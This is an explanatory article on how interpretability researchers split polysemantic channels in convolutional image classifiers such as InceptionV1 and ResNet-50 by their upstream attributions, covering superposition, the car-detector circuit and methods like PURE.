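# Splitting polysemantic convolutional channels by their upstream circuits

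## What does it mean for a channel to have several meanings?

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a stack of layers. Each layer applies a set of pattern detectors, called channels, at every position of the image, using the outputs of the layer before it. Some channels respond to one recognisable thing, such as a curve in a particular orientation, and are called monosemantic. Others respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Polysemantic channels hinder mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes by studying its individual parts. Since 2024 several groups have tried to split these channels by cause. They identify which channels in the preceding layer made a polysemantic channel respond each time, and treat each recurring pattern of causes as a separate detector.

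### What a channel computes

A colour photograph enters the network as a grid of pixels with three numbers each, for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one grid into another, usually with many more numbers at each position, and each of those numbers belongs to one channel. To get a channel's value at some position, the network takes a small window of the preceding grid around that position, say three by three, multiplies every number in the window by a weight, adds up the products, and adds a constant, the bias. The result is the pre-activation:

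z = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

The a's are the values in the window from all the upstream channels (those of the layer directly before), the w's are the weights, and b is the bias. A nonlinearity then acts on z. In the networks that matter most here, it is the ReLU, or rectified linear unit, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so the channel's output is max(0, z). The channel "fires" at a position when its output there is above zero. Activity in an upstream channel raises z through a positive weight and lowers it through a negative one.

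The weights are the same at every position, which is why a channel counts as one detector: whatever excites it in the top left corner excites it in the bottom right as well. Nobody chooses what a given channel will detect. A training algorithm adjusts all the weights and biases together until the last layer names the right class often enough, and researchers find out afterwards what the channels in between have come to respond to. (Papers often write "unit" or "neuron" for a channel. Strictly, a neuron is the detector at one position and the channel is the whole sheet of them.)

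Most of the evidence comes from classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Two networks appear often in this work. InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet, is a 2014 Google design whose individual channels researchers have studied in unusual detail. ResNet-50, a common test case for the newer splitting methods, is a fifty-layer network built from blocks that each add their output to their input.

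### Finding out what a channel responds to

The simplest approach is to run a large dataset through the network and keep the channel's top-activating images, which are the images or image patches on which the channel fires most strongly. These are real photographs and can show variety, but they don't separate what makes the channel fire from what merely appears alongside it. If a channel's top images all show boats, for example, the channel may be detecting the water around them.

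The alternative is to build an image that excites the channel. Starting from random noise, a program computes how the channel's activation would change with each pixel, adjusts all the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. Whatever appears in the finished picture is there because it made the channel fire more, so this method is better at isolating causes. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017) describe its problems in *Feature Visualization*. Without constraints, the optimisation produces high-frequency noise that excites the channel strongly but resembles no photograph. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before each step partly fixes this, because only patterns robust to such changes survive. A single optimised image also tends to show just one of the things a channel responds to, so they optimise several images together and add a term to the objective that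 penalises similarity between them.

One of their examples, channel 143 of the InceptionV1 layer mixed4a, shows why it helps to use both methods. A single optimised image seemed to show the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. The diverse set included images without eyes, which suggested that the channel responds to fur texture instead. The top-activating photographs were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon whose texture and colour resembled dog fur.

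A channel that responds to several kinds of input is usually called "multifaceted", a term that *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces to work by Nguyen and colleagues in 2016. A polysemantic channel is a multifaceted one whose kinds of input are unrelated. Channel 9 of layer mixed5a, for example, responds to several kinds of ball that look quite different from each other, so it is multifaceted but not polysemantic. Someone has to judge whether the inputs are related, and this matters for scoring a split.

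### Channel 4e:55

The standard example of a polysemantic channel is 4e:55, channel 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1. *Feature Visualization* (2017) described it as responding to cats, foxes and cars. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay that set out a programme for studying networks through the connections between their channels, listed cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs. The lists differ a little because people wrote them by looking at pictures.

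The optimised images suggest that 4e:55 does not detect a feature cats and cars share, such as an arrangement that might look like either two headlights above a grille or two eyes above a mouth. If the channel responded to a common property, one would expect optimisation to produce it in a generic form, since the procedure doesn't require a whole cat or car. Olah and colleagues instead report a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts. The shared arrangement would also not easily explain the legs.

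If a channel detects a property that its objects share, it should also fire on other objects with that property. The explainer site AISafety.info uses "sleekness" as its example. A channel that detected sleekness in cats and cars should fire on snakes and ferrets too. The site says researchers have run such tests on these channels and found that they respond only to cats and cars, but it cites no experiment, so the main evidence is still the optimised images. They are good evidence against any shared property that a person would think to name, but weaker evidence against one that nobody has thought of.

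Top-activating images alone would have been even weaker evidence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey by Shi, Li and colleagues, cites a 2021 result by Bolukbasi and colleagues, who studied a language model and found coherent patterns in the top examples of randomly chosen directions about as often as in those of trained neurons. For vision networks, *Feature Visualization* reports that random mixtures of channels often look interpretable too, but less often than single channels do. One or two clear themes in a channel's top images are therefore poor evidence about its mechanism.

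Channel 4e:55 is not unusual. More recently, Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) found a ResNet-50 channel that fires strongly for both digital clocks and cauliflowers, which they describe in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*.

### Twenty-five connections in one

A channel with two meanings is a small inconvenience for someone who only wants to label channels, since the label can list both. It is a bigger problem for someone who wants to interpret the weights. Suppose one channel detects wheels and a channel in the next layer detects cars. A positive weight between them means that wheels count as evidence for a car. Olah and colleagues use the word "circuit" for a set of channels, together with the weights between them, that jointly compute something. Studying a circuit consists largely of interpreting weights in this way.

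Now suppose that the earlier channel responds to cat faces and car fronts, and the later one to kittens and lorries. The weight between them is still one positive number. It may be there because cat faces are evidence for kittens, or because car fronts are evidence for lorries, but it also makes cat faces count towards lorries and car fronts towards kittens. Two meanings on each side give four connections. Olah and colleagues use an example with five meanings on each side, where a single weight carries 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A chain of three such channels has 125 combinations. Olah and colleagues call polysemantic channels a major challenge for the study of circuits.

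### Superposition, and other ways to get a mixture

The leading explanation for why training produces polysemantic channels is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has channels by spreading features over shared channels. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a wheel. Olah and colleagues introduced the term "superposition" in 2020 to describe a pattern in InceptionV1, where one layer has a clean car detector and the next spreads the car feature over channels that mainly detect dogs. They argued that sharing channels leaves others free for more important work and does little harm as long as cars and dogs rarely appear together.

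A small example from Shi and colleagues shows how much depends on that last condition. Suppose two features, cat and car, are each present with probability p, independently of each other, and must be stored in a single number. If the number stores only the cat, the readout is wrong whenever a car is present, so the expected error is p. The features can instead share the number by storing cat minus car, which gives +1 for a cat, −1 for a car, and 0 for neither. A later layer can then read a positive number as a cat and a negative number as a car. This fails only when both are present, because they cancel to 0 and the readout misses both, so the expected error is 2p². At p = 1/100, the expected error is 0.01 without sharing and 0.0002 with it, which is fifty times lower. At p = 1/2 the two options tie, and for more common features sharing is worse.

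The values of n channels at one position are a point in n-dimensional space, and a feature is a direction in that space. Only n directions can be exactly perpendicular, but the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n, so a layer can represent more features than it has channels. When one feature is present, the features whose directions overlap with it appear to be slightly present too. Rare features seldom interfere in this way, and a ReLU can remove small amounts of false signal.

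Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that training does find such arrangements. They trained very small ReLU networks to compress five features of varying importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were nearly always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, much like the cat and car above. At 90%, it kept all five, spread out like the corners of a pentagon. The data were synthetic, and Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks.

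Polysemanticity describes what a channel responds to, and superposition is one possible explanation for it. Suppose a layer has two channels and two features. If channel A holds cat plus car and channel B holds cat minus car, both channels respond to both features. Half the sum of A and B recovers the cat feature exactly, and half the difference recovers the car feature. The channels are polysemantic without superposition, because the layer stores no more features than it has channels and the feature directions are perpendicular, though not aligned with the channel axes. In convolutional networks, a ReLU acts on each channel separately, which makes training more likely to align features with channels. Elhage and colleagues call this a privileged basis and note that it doesn't guarantee alignment.

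A channel can also become polysemantic by accident. Lecomte and colleagues, whose work Shi and colleagues review, studied models with at least as many dimensions as features. The random starting weights can put two features on the same neuron, and some common training pressures then keep them there. So a cat-and-car channel does not prove that the network had too few channels. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody had measured as of September 2026 how much of the polysemanticity in trained networks comes from each of superposition, mismatch and accident.

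### Splitting by cause

In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped it might be possible to resolve polysemantic channels by "unfolding" a network, which would turn each channel into several pure features, each responding to a single thing. One way to attempt this is to train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses all of a layer's activations as combinations of a larger set of features, few of them active at once. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that this separates some polysemantic channels in InceptionV1's early layers. But a sparse autoencoder only approximates the activations, and replacing them with its approximation can change the network's output.

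A channel's pre-activation is a sum, so its value alone doesn't show what produced it. A value of 3 from 4e:55 looks the same whether it came from a cat or a car. Splitting by cause therefore uses the separate terms of the sum. If cat faces excite the channel through upstream detectors for eyes and fur, and car fronts through upstream detectors for metal and headlights, then listing how much each upstream channel contributed to each firing should sort the firings into cats and cars without anyone looking at the pictures. PURE, a method from 2024, rests on the hypothesis that a channel becomes polysemantic because several circuits pass through it. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of the methods, explicitly states the working assumption that when two different concepts activate the same channel, the network should have used different upstream circuits to get there.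 In practice, these methods examine only the last step of each circuit, from the preceding layer to the channel.

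## How do earlier channels build a car detector, and why does the car later share channels?

Splitting by cause only works if different concepts reach a channel through different upstream channels. In the second half of *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues describe a case where one can look for this in the weights of three consecutive layers of InceptionV1. Channels in mixed4b that detect parts of cars feed a car detector in mixed4c, and the car detector feeds several channels in mixed4d that mainly detect dogs.

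### Reading a kernel

The weights between two convolutional layers form a four-dimensional array, as Voss, Cammarata and colleagues explain in *Visualizing Weights* (2021). Two dimensions are the horizontal and vertical offset within the patch that a channel reads at one position, and the other two are the upstream channel and the receiving channel. The weights between one upstream channel and one receiving channel form a two-dimensional grid, such as five by five, called a kernel. A positive weight in the kernel's top left corner lets upstream activity in the top left of the patch raise the receiving channel's pre-activation.

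The weights mean little to someone who doesn't know what the upstream channel detects, so Voss and colleagues put an optimised image of each channel next to its weights. Olah (2023), in *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, compares these images to the variable names in a computer program, with the weights as the code. A suggestive name makes the code easier to follow, but it isn't decisive evidence of what the variable holds. To trust a description of a car detector, a reader also has to check the window and wheel detectors that feed it, then their inputs, if necessary all the way back to the pixels.

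Some kernels are easy to read, such as those connecting simpler curve detectors to the curve detectors in the earlier layer mixed3b. Olah and colleagues found that when the two detectors have the same orientation, the kernel has strong positive weights along a curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. The mixed3b detector therefore responds when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. When the simpler detector has the opposite orientation, the weights along the curve are negative.

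The same kind of reading works for objects made of parts. Suppose a car detector reads a three-by-three patch and has two upstream channels, one for car windows and one for wheels. These weights are invented, and each applies to all three places in its row:

| Row of the patch | Weight from the window channel | Weight from the wheel channel |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | +1 | −1 |
| Middle | 0 | 0 |
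| Bottom | −1 | +1 |

An upright car might give a window activation of 1 in the top middle and a wheel activation of 1 in each bottom corner. With no bias, the pre-activation is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the car is upside down, the same three activations are multiplied by weights of −1, so the pre-activation is −3 and the ReLU outputs 0. A window and two wheels side by side in the middle row also give 0. The detector therefore needs the parts in the right arrangement, which the two kernels specify.

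Many of InceptionV1's channels sit behind a bottleneck, a one-by-one convolution that reduces the preceding layer to fewer channels before a three-by-three or five-by-five convolution is applied. To get the kernels in *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues multiply the two sets of weights together, which connects the two wide layers directly but ignores the ReLU in between. Voss and colleagues call the results "expanded weights" and explain that they skip the bottleneck because it compresses so much information that its channels are often polysemantic themselves.

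Expanded weights can be close to zero even when an earlier channel influences a later one. Voss and colleagues give the example of a channel that detects object boundaries where fine texture meets coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A fine-texture channel two layers back excites this detector in some images and inhibits it in others. Multiplying out the weights cancels the two effects, so the expanded kernel is close to zero.

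### The car detector

The car detector is channel 447 of mixed4c, or 4c:447. Olah and colleagues link it to three channels in the previous layer, 4b:237, 4b:373 and 4b:491. In his talk, Olah says that windows, wheels and the car body define it. The kernels put the windows at the top of the patch and the wheels at the bottom, as in the invented example.

Three channels are a small selection from a layer of roughly 500, so the pattern might partly reflect which channels were chosen. Voss and colleagues provide a partial check. For each position in a car neuron's patch, they treated the weights from all the upstream channels as a single direction and built an optimised image for that direction. In the resulting grid, window features again appear broadly above wheel features. Olah co-wrote both essays, so this is more a second method than an independent replication.

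Olah and colleagues describe 4c:447 as a pure car detector, and the main inputs they show support this, since all are car parts in the places where a car has them. But the evidence is thinner than for curve detectors, for which they list seven kinds, including responses to artificially drawn curves, responses to rotated photographs, and a version of the circuit with every weight set by hand. For the car detector, they rely mainly on the weights, and only on the large ones. A five-by-five kernel for each of 500 upstream channels comes to 12,500 weights. Voss and colleagues say that they don't know how much of a channel's behaviour comes from the long tail of small weights, and that polysemantic neurons suggest it could be important. If many small weights together made 4c:447 respond weakly to something other than cars, the published description would probably miss it, so it is safer to call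 the channel fairly pure.

### The car moves in with the dogs

In mixed4d, the car feature goes to the dog channels and others like them, rather than to another, perhaps more refined, car detector. Olah and colleagues link to three of these channels, 4d:241, 4d:277 and 4d:417.

Spreading a feature over several channels lets a later layer recover it even though no single channel is devoted to it. Suppose there are two kinds of dog feature, say snouts and floppy ears, and two channels, A and B. A responds to snouts and to cars, and B responds to floppy ears and to cars:

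- A snout gives A = 1, B = 0.
- A floppy ear gives A = 0, B = 1.
- A car gives A = 1, B = 1.

A channel in the following layer that computes max(0, A + B − 1) equals 1 for a car and 0 for either dog feature alone. Another that computes max(0, A − B) equals 1 for a snout and 0 for a floppy ear or a car. So two channels can carry three features, and later channels can separate them. As with the cat and car stored in one number, the scheme fails when features occur together. A snout and a floppy ear in the same place give A = 1 and B = 1, the same values as a car. Someone who looked only at A would find that it responds to both snouts and cars, and might look for a property they share.

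### Is the mixing deliberate?

Olah and colleagues infer from this circuit that polysemantic neurons are "in some sense, deliberate". The network had a pure car channel in mixed4c and mixed cars with dogs one layer later. If detecting cars and detecting dogs had been so entangled that the network could not easily avoid mixed channels, one would expect the mixture to be present from the start. They conclude that the mixing probably serves to save channels.

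The first half of this argument is convincing if 4c:447 is as pure as it looks. The network evidently separates cars from dogs before mixing them in mixed4d, so the mixing does not come from an inability to separate them. It also doesn't seem to come from a visual property that cars and dogs share, since the car signal comes from a channel built from window and wheel detectors.

The second half, that mixing saves channels, is much less certain. A trained network's weights don't show why training produced them. A shortage of channels in mixed4d would produce mixing, but so could an accident of the starting weights that training left in place because it did little harm. Telling these apart would require retraining the network under different conditions, for example with more channels in mixed4d, and seeing whether cars got a channel of their own.

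The car feature may share channels with dog features simply because there are so many dog channels. ImageNet classifiers have to tell apart about a hundred dog breeds, and Olah and colleagues note that InceptionV1 has many channels for dog-related features. If training spread a feature over channels at random, the feature would often end up in dog channels.

Olah and colleagues take the positive weight from the car detector to a dog channel to mean that the channel stores the car alongside the dog. The weight could also mean that cars are evidence for dogs, just as a positive weight from wheels to cars makes wheels evidence for a car. The storage interpretation is more plausible, since a car is not part of a dog, but it would have stronger support if a later channel recovered the car, as max(0, A + B − 1) does above. Their case for curve detectors includes this kind of evidence, where later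 channels for circles and spirals use the curves as expected, but they don't trace any such channel in the car example.

Finally, this is one circuit in one trained network. Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and a few other simple features in several architectures, including AlexNet, VGG19 and a ResNet, but they call that evidence anecdotal, and it doesn't cover the car circuit. By 2023, Olah was presenting superposition as a hypothesis that toy models demonstrate and for which large models offer suggestive evidence. The car circuit is likewise at most suggestive evidence of why channels mix, but it is better evidence of how they mix, which is what matters for splitting them.

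### Later work on the same layers

Most of the newer work on InceptionV1 uses sparse autoencoders. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* covers only early layers, before the car detector. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (Bozoukov, 2025) covers mixed4a to mixed4e, including all three layers of the car circuit. Its autoencoders describe each position with at most 32 active features. To follow a circuit, Bozoukov removes the activation vector most closely related to a feature, finds the vector in the next layer that changes most, and looks up the feature closest to it.

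Bozoukov traces a circuit for animals this way. Two mixed4b features, for animals facing left and right, lead to a mixed4c feature for animal faces. That feature leads to three mixed4d features, one for dogs with fluffy white fur and two for dog legs. The paper doesn't discuss cars, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the earlier account of where the car feature goes in later layers.

One of its measurements is relevant to the dog channels. InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches with different kernel sizes, and the network joins their outputs at the end of the layer. In mixed4d, the five-by-five branch accounts for only about 40% to 60% of a typical animal-part feature. The rest must lie in other branches, so each of these features uses at least two channels. This fits the view that mixed4d's features don't line up with its channels. It also suggests that "dog detector" is a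 loose name for a channel such as 4d:417, which may hold parts of several dog features as well as part of the car feature. But it can't show that the layer has too few channels, because features can be misaligned with channels even when there are enough.

### Two groups of weights

If the account in *Zoom In* is right, one can write the pre-activation of a dog-and-car channel in mixed4d as

z = (terms from dog-related channels) + (terms from the car detector) + (all other terms) + b

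The channel fires for dogs because of the weights in the first bracket and for cars because of those in the second. A person can tell the two groups apart by looking up what each upstream channel detects, so they don't have to work out the two meanings from the mixed channel itself.

Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. Here, setting the weights from 4c:447 to zero should make the dog channel respond less to cars and leave its response to dogs almost unchanged. If the channel still fired strongly for cars, it would have to be getting input about cars from other channels too, perhaps those in mixed4c that detect wheels or shiny metal. *Zoom In* doesn't report this experiment for the car circuit.

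The groups are easy to interpret in this case because information about the car comes through a channel that detects little else. But one layer later, the cat-and-car channel 4e:55 takes its input from mixed4d, where that information is already spread across dog channels. Its car group might therefore consist largely of channels that look like dog detectors, and some of these might also help it recognise cats. A weight from a shared channel would belong to both groups, so the weights could not be divided cleanly in two. The overall pattern could still differ, since a car would activate a particular combination of mixed4d channels that a cat would not.

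Automatic grouping of the weights has a similar problem. Voss and colleagues tried compressing channels' incoming weights into a few components, each a set of weights that tend to go together. With the basic version of the method, one component of a boundary detector combined the inputs for fine texture on one side with those for fine texture on the other, although these are separate cases. For connections that span several layers, they suggested measuring the inputs' influence separately for many images and looking for the main cases in the results. In the last step into a channel, the weights are the same for every image, and only the activations they multiply change between a dog and a car.

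## How is each upstream channel's share in a firing measured?

The splitting methods describe each firing by an attribution vector, a list of numbers giving each upstream channel's contribution to that firing. A strong weight from a wheel detector contributes nothing in a picture without wheels, because the activation it multiplies is zero.

### An invented channel

In this example with invented numbers, a channel fires for cars and for cats. Its five upstream channels detect windows, wheels, whiskers, fur and edges. It reads a single position of the preceding layer, so it has one weight for each upstream channel. Its bias is −0.5.

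| Upstream channel | Weight | Activation (car) | Contribution (car) | Activation (cat) | Contribution (cat) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Window | 1.0 | 2 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheel | 0.8 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Whisker | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Fur | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Edge | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 | | −0.5 |
| Pre-activation | | | 3.6 | | 3.2 |

The contribution of upstream channel i is cᵢ = wᵢaᵢ, and the contributions plus the bias add up to the pre-activation. Switching off channel i therefore subtracts cᵢ from the pre-activation. In the car image, switching off the wheel channel lowers it by 1.6, from 3.6 to 2.0. The vector of contributions leaves out the bias because it is the same in every firing and so can't help sort them.

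The two pre-activations are nearly equal, but the attribution vectors, (2.0, 1.6, 0, 0, 0.5) for the car and (0, 0, 1.8, 1.4, 0.5) for the cat, are very different. A standard way to compare them is cosine similarity, the sum of the products of matching entries divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Only the edge entry is above zero in both vectors, so the sum is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The lengths are about 2.61 and 2.33, so the similarity is about 0.04.

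### Gradients and relevance

Bağcı and colleagues multiply weights by activations as in the table. The other two methods use a formula that applies to any pair of layers. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, multiply each upstream activation by a gradient, the rate at which the channel's output changes with that activation:

Rᵢ = aᵢ × ∂A/∂aᵢ

Here A is the output of the channel under study. The pre-activation changes by wᵢ for each unit of aᵢ, and a ReLU passes that change through unchanged when the pre-activation is above zero. The gradient is then wᵢ, and Rᵢ is the contribution from the table. If the pre-activation is below zero, the ReLU's gradient is zero, so the whole vector is zero. Hesse and colleagues use the same product and call it Input×Gradient.

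Dreyer and colleagues derive the formula from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that usually explains a network's final decision by passing a quantity called relevance back from layer to layer. LRP can also start at a hidden channel. The library *zennit crp*, for example, does this to break a high-level concept down into lower-level ones. LRP sets the starting channel's relevance to its activation, then divides this among the upstream channels in proportion to their contributions. In the car image, the wheel channel receives 1.6/3.6 of a relevance of 3.6, which is again 1.6.

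That calculation includes the bias in the denominator. Dreyer and colleagues write the rule without a bias, so their denominator is the sum of the contributions, 4.1. The wheel channel then receives 1.6/4.1 × 3.6, or about 1.4, and the other entries shrink by the same factor. Integrated gradients, which Hesse and colleagues mention as an alternative, averages the gradient along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. For this channel it gives the same slightly shorter vector. The vectors from all these methods point in the same direction, so the choice between methods hardly matters for a single linear step.

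### Several layers at once

The choice matters more if the attribution runs back through several layers. Suppose the window channel is itself computed as max(0, p − q), where p comes from a glass detector and q from a foliage detector. In the car image p is 5 and q is 3, which gives the window activation of 2. There are now at least three reasonable answers to how much glass and foliage contributed to the car firing:

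- Gradient times activation gives 5 for glass and −3 for foliage. The basic LRP rule gives the same, and the two agree through any number of ReLU layers if the biases take their share.
- LRP has refined rules, and some of them pass relevance only along positive contributions. Such a rule gives 2 for glass and 0 for foliage.
- Switching off the glass detector lowers the window activation from 2 to 0, so the pre-activation drops by 2. Switching off the foliage detector raises it by 3.

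The gradient describes small changes, for which 5 and −3 are correct. But the ReLU stops the window channel at zero, so removing the glass can't lower the pre-activation by 5. Over several layers, "contribution" therefore has more than one meaning, and two methods could group the same firings differently. Dreyer and colleagues look only one layer back for simplicity, which avoids this problem, and leave clustering on whole circuits to future work. As a result, the vector identifies causes only by upstream channel. If the window channel also responded to picture frames, a firing caused by a frame would get the same entry as one caused by a car window.

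### Positions and kernels

A channel can fire at many positions in one image, so researchers have to decide which firing to explain. Bağcı and colleagues treat each position as a separate case and keep those where the channel is most active, so one image can supply several vectors. Hesse and colleagues sum the attributions over all positions, which gives one vector per image.

In a picture with a car on the left and a cat on the right, measuring the invented channel position by position yields the two vectors from the table. Summing them gives (2.0, 1.6, 1.8, 1.4, 1.0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with the car vector and 0.68 with the cat vector, so it doesn't clearly belong to either. Taking only the peak would give the car vector and ignore the cat.

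Summing over positions can also include contributions from the background. The last layers of ResNet-50 have a grid of 7 × 7 positions for an image of the usual size. Suppose the car or the cat occupies one position and the other 48 contain only faint edges, with an edge activation of 0.5. At each of these 48, the contribution is 0.25 and the pre-activation is −0.25, so the channel doesn't fire. These positions add nothing if the sum uses the channel's output after the ReLU, but if it uses the values before the ReLU, they add 48 × 0.25 = 12 to the edge entry and raise the similarity between the car image and the cat image from 0.04 to 0.96. Hesse and colleagues apply their method to the last convolutional layer and don't specify whether the ReLU is included. They also average over many images of a class, which evens out differences between images but doesn't remove a background that all of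 them share.

Kernels wider than 1×1 add another sum. In a 3×3 kernel, each upstream channel contributes through nine weights, and a vector with one entry per channel has to add those nine contributions together. In the car detector with window and wheel kernels from the previous section, a window at the top of the patch contributes +1 and one at the bottom contributes −1. If both are present, the entry for windows is 0, the same as if there were no windows. Two meanings that used the same parts in different arrangements could be hard to tell apart for the same reason. One could keep a separate entry for each position in the kernel, but this makes the vector nine times as long.

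The question doesn't come up in the linear layers and 1×1 convolutions to which Bağcı and colleagues restrict their method, or in the last convolution of a ResNet-50 block, which is also 1×1. It does come up for ResNet-34, which Dreyer and colleagues also test, because its blocks end in a 3×3 convolution and their vectors have one entry per upstream channel.

### Length and sign

A faint car and a bright car should count as the same cause. Suppose every activation in the two images from the table falls to a quarter of its value. The channel still fires, though weakly, in both (0.525 for the car and 0.425 for the cat), and both vectors shrink to a quarter of their length. The straight-line distance from the faint car to the bright car is 1.96, but the distance from the faint car to the faint cat is only 0.86. A method that groups vectors by distance might therefore put the two faint images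 together.

Bağcı and colleagues prevent this by scaling every vector to length 1, which makes the vectors for the faint car and the bright car identical. Hesse and colleagues don't need this step when they compare two classes, because cosine similarity ignores length. Dreyer and colleagues describe no rescaling, but they use only the 100 images on which a channel fires most strongly, and the strengths of those firings probably differ much less than in this example. Rescaling also has a drawback, since a weak firing with many small, accidental contributions counts as much as a strong, clear one.

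Contributions can be negative. Upstream activations are never below zero after a ReLU, so a contribution's sign comes from its weight. Suppose the invented channel also had a weight of −1.5 from a dog-snout detector, which keeps it from firing for dogs. In the car and cat images, the snout detector is inactive, so its contribution is 0, as if there were no connection. An attribution vector therefore includes inhibition that occurred but leaves out inhibitors that had to stay inactive for the channel to fire.

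Most ResNets apply batch normalisation between a convolution and the ReLU. In a trained network, it subtracts a stored mean from the channel's value, divides by a stored standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. These steps are all linear, so one can fold them into the convolution's weights and bias. With a mean of 1.1, a standard deviation of 2, a scale of 1 and no shift, every weight of the invented channel halves and the bias becomes −0.8. The car's pre-activation is then 2.05 − 0.8 = 1.25. Folding multiplies every entry of the vector by the same factor, so similarities between firings of the same channel do not change. If the learned scale is negative, every sign flips, and someone who used the convolution's weights alone would mistake excitation for inhibition.

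### The skip connection

ResNets have a more serious complication, the skip connection that carries each block's input past its layers to its output. In the last stage of ResNet-50, a block first reduces 2,048 channels to 512, applies a three-by-three convolution to those, and expands them to 2,048 again with a 1×1 convolution. The network then adds the block's input, channel by channel, and applies the ReLU. The output of channel k is

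max(0, zₖ + sₖ)

where zₖ is the pre-activation from the 1×1 convolution, including batch normalisation, and sₖ is the output of channel k in the block before. (The first block of each stage changes the number of channels, so its skip path has a convolution of its own.) The 512 channels just before the last convolution are the obvious upstream layer, but they account only for zₖ.

Suppose the invented channel sits at the end of such a block. An image of a boat gives it an edge activation of 1, nothing from the other four upstream channels, and 3.0 through the skip connection. The edge contribution and the bias cancel, so z is 0 and the channel fires at 3.0 only because of the skip connection. Its attribution vector is (0, 0, 0, 0, 0.5). After scaling to length 1, this vector looks like one from a firing caused only by edges.

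Adding a sixth entry for the skip connection would make the entries plus the bias add up to the full value again. But that entry is the output of an earlier channel, which may itself have several meanings. If the skip connection contributes 3.0 for both the car and the cat, their similarity rises from 0.04 to 0.61, and Hesse and colleagues count a channel as polysemantic only when the similarity is below 0.5. Another option is to use the whole output of the preceding block as the upstream layer. The gradient then covers both paths, but it also passes through three convolutions with ReLUs between them, which brings back the ambiguity of attributing through several layers.

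Neither Dreyer and colleagues nor Hesse and colleagues mention the skip connection. Dreyer and colleagues study the "penultimate layer" and attribute to the layer below it. In ResNet-50 the penultimate layer has 2,048 neurons, so it could be either the last convolution or the output of the whole block. The instructions in the *PURE* code repository include a step that computes relevances in advance, but they don't show which it is. Hesse and colleagues name the last convolutional layer, which suggests that their upstream layer is the set of 512 channels inside the block and that they leave out the skip.

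This doesn't invalidate either method, because a vector without the skip still correctly describes how the last convolution's input differs between two firings. A method that only divides that convolution's weights may need nothing more. But how much of each firing the vector explains remains an open question. Neither paper reports the size of sₖ relative to zₖ for each channel, though this would be easy. Bağcı and colleagues define a unit as the output of one linear step, so the contributions and bias always add up to the unit's full pre-activation. If a skip connection joins after that step, its contribution is not part of the unit they split.

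### Why not compare the activations directly?

Multiplying the activations by the weights removes features that don't affect the channel under study. Comparing the activations alone would be simpler, but it would count those features too. If a sixth upstream channel detects grass and has a weight of 0, a car on a lawn gives the activations (2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 6), a cat on a lawn (0, 0, 2, 2, 1, 6), and a car on a road (2, 2, 0, 0, 1, 0). By activations, the car on the lawn has a similarity of 0.82 with the cat on the lawn and only 0.45 with the car on the road. After multiplication by the weights, the two cars have identical attribution vectors, and the similarity between the car and the cat returns to 0.04.

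Channels in a layer that read the same position share one upstream activation vector, but each has its own attribution vector. If another channel in the layer detected lawns, the entry for grass would be the largest in its attribution vector.

Dreyer and colleagues compare their attributions with activations from the channel's own layer, which O'Mahony and colleagues had earlier used for grouping. They measure the distance between pairs of a channel's top images using attributions, activations, and CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. In all three ResNets they test, attribution distances correlate better with CLIP distances than activation distances do. They find activations misleading when the relevant part of the image is small. For example, one channel responds to vegetation on the horizon, but activations exaggerate the differences between its top images because some contain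 aeroplanes or boats.

The result agrees with the grass example, but the test may favour attributions somewhat. CLIP receives only the part of each image that matters to the channel, whereas the activations come from the whole image. Dreyer and colleagues find the relevant part with LRP, a close relative of the method they are testing.

Bağcı and colleagues report a more mixed comparison on DINOv2, a vision transformer rather than a convolutional network. They group raw activations, use the centre of each group as a new feature, and compare these features with ones from attributions. The activation features score higher on the coherence of their top images, at 79 to 80 against 65. They consider this unsurprising because the coherence score uses the same activation space in which the groups were formed. The attribution features do better on a test of how well a single concept predicts a feature's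 strength across new images, at 34 against 26 to 27, and in the judgements of a panel of three vision-language models. The two methods also turn groups into new units differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of using attributions.

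## How does PURE sort a channel's firings into virtual neurons?

Once each firing has an attribution vector, PURE groups the vectors with a standard clustering algorithm, and each group is a virtual neuron. PURE builds on a 2023 method that also clustered a channel's top images but compared them by the activations of the channel's own layer.

### Concept vectors

In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors* (2023), O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues studied Inception V3, a successor to InceptionV1, and mainly a layer of 2,048 channels near its end. They ran 130 images from each ImageNet class through the network and averaged each channel's activations over all positions, which gave a list of 2,048 numbers for each image. For each channel they studied, they took the 100 images that activated it most and grouped them by the distance between their lists.

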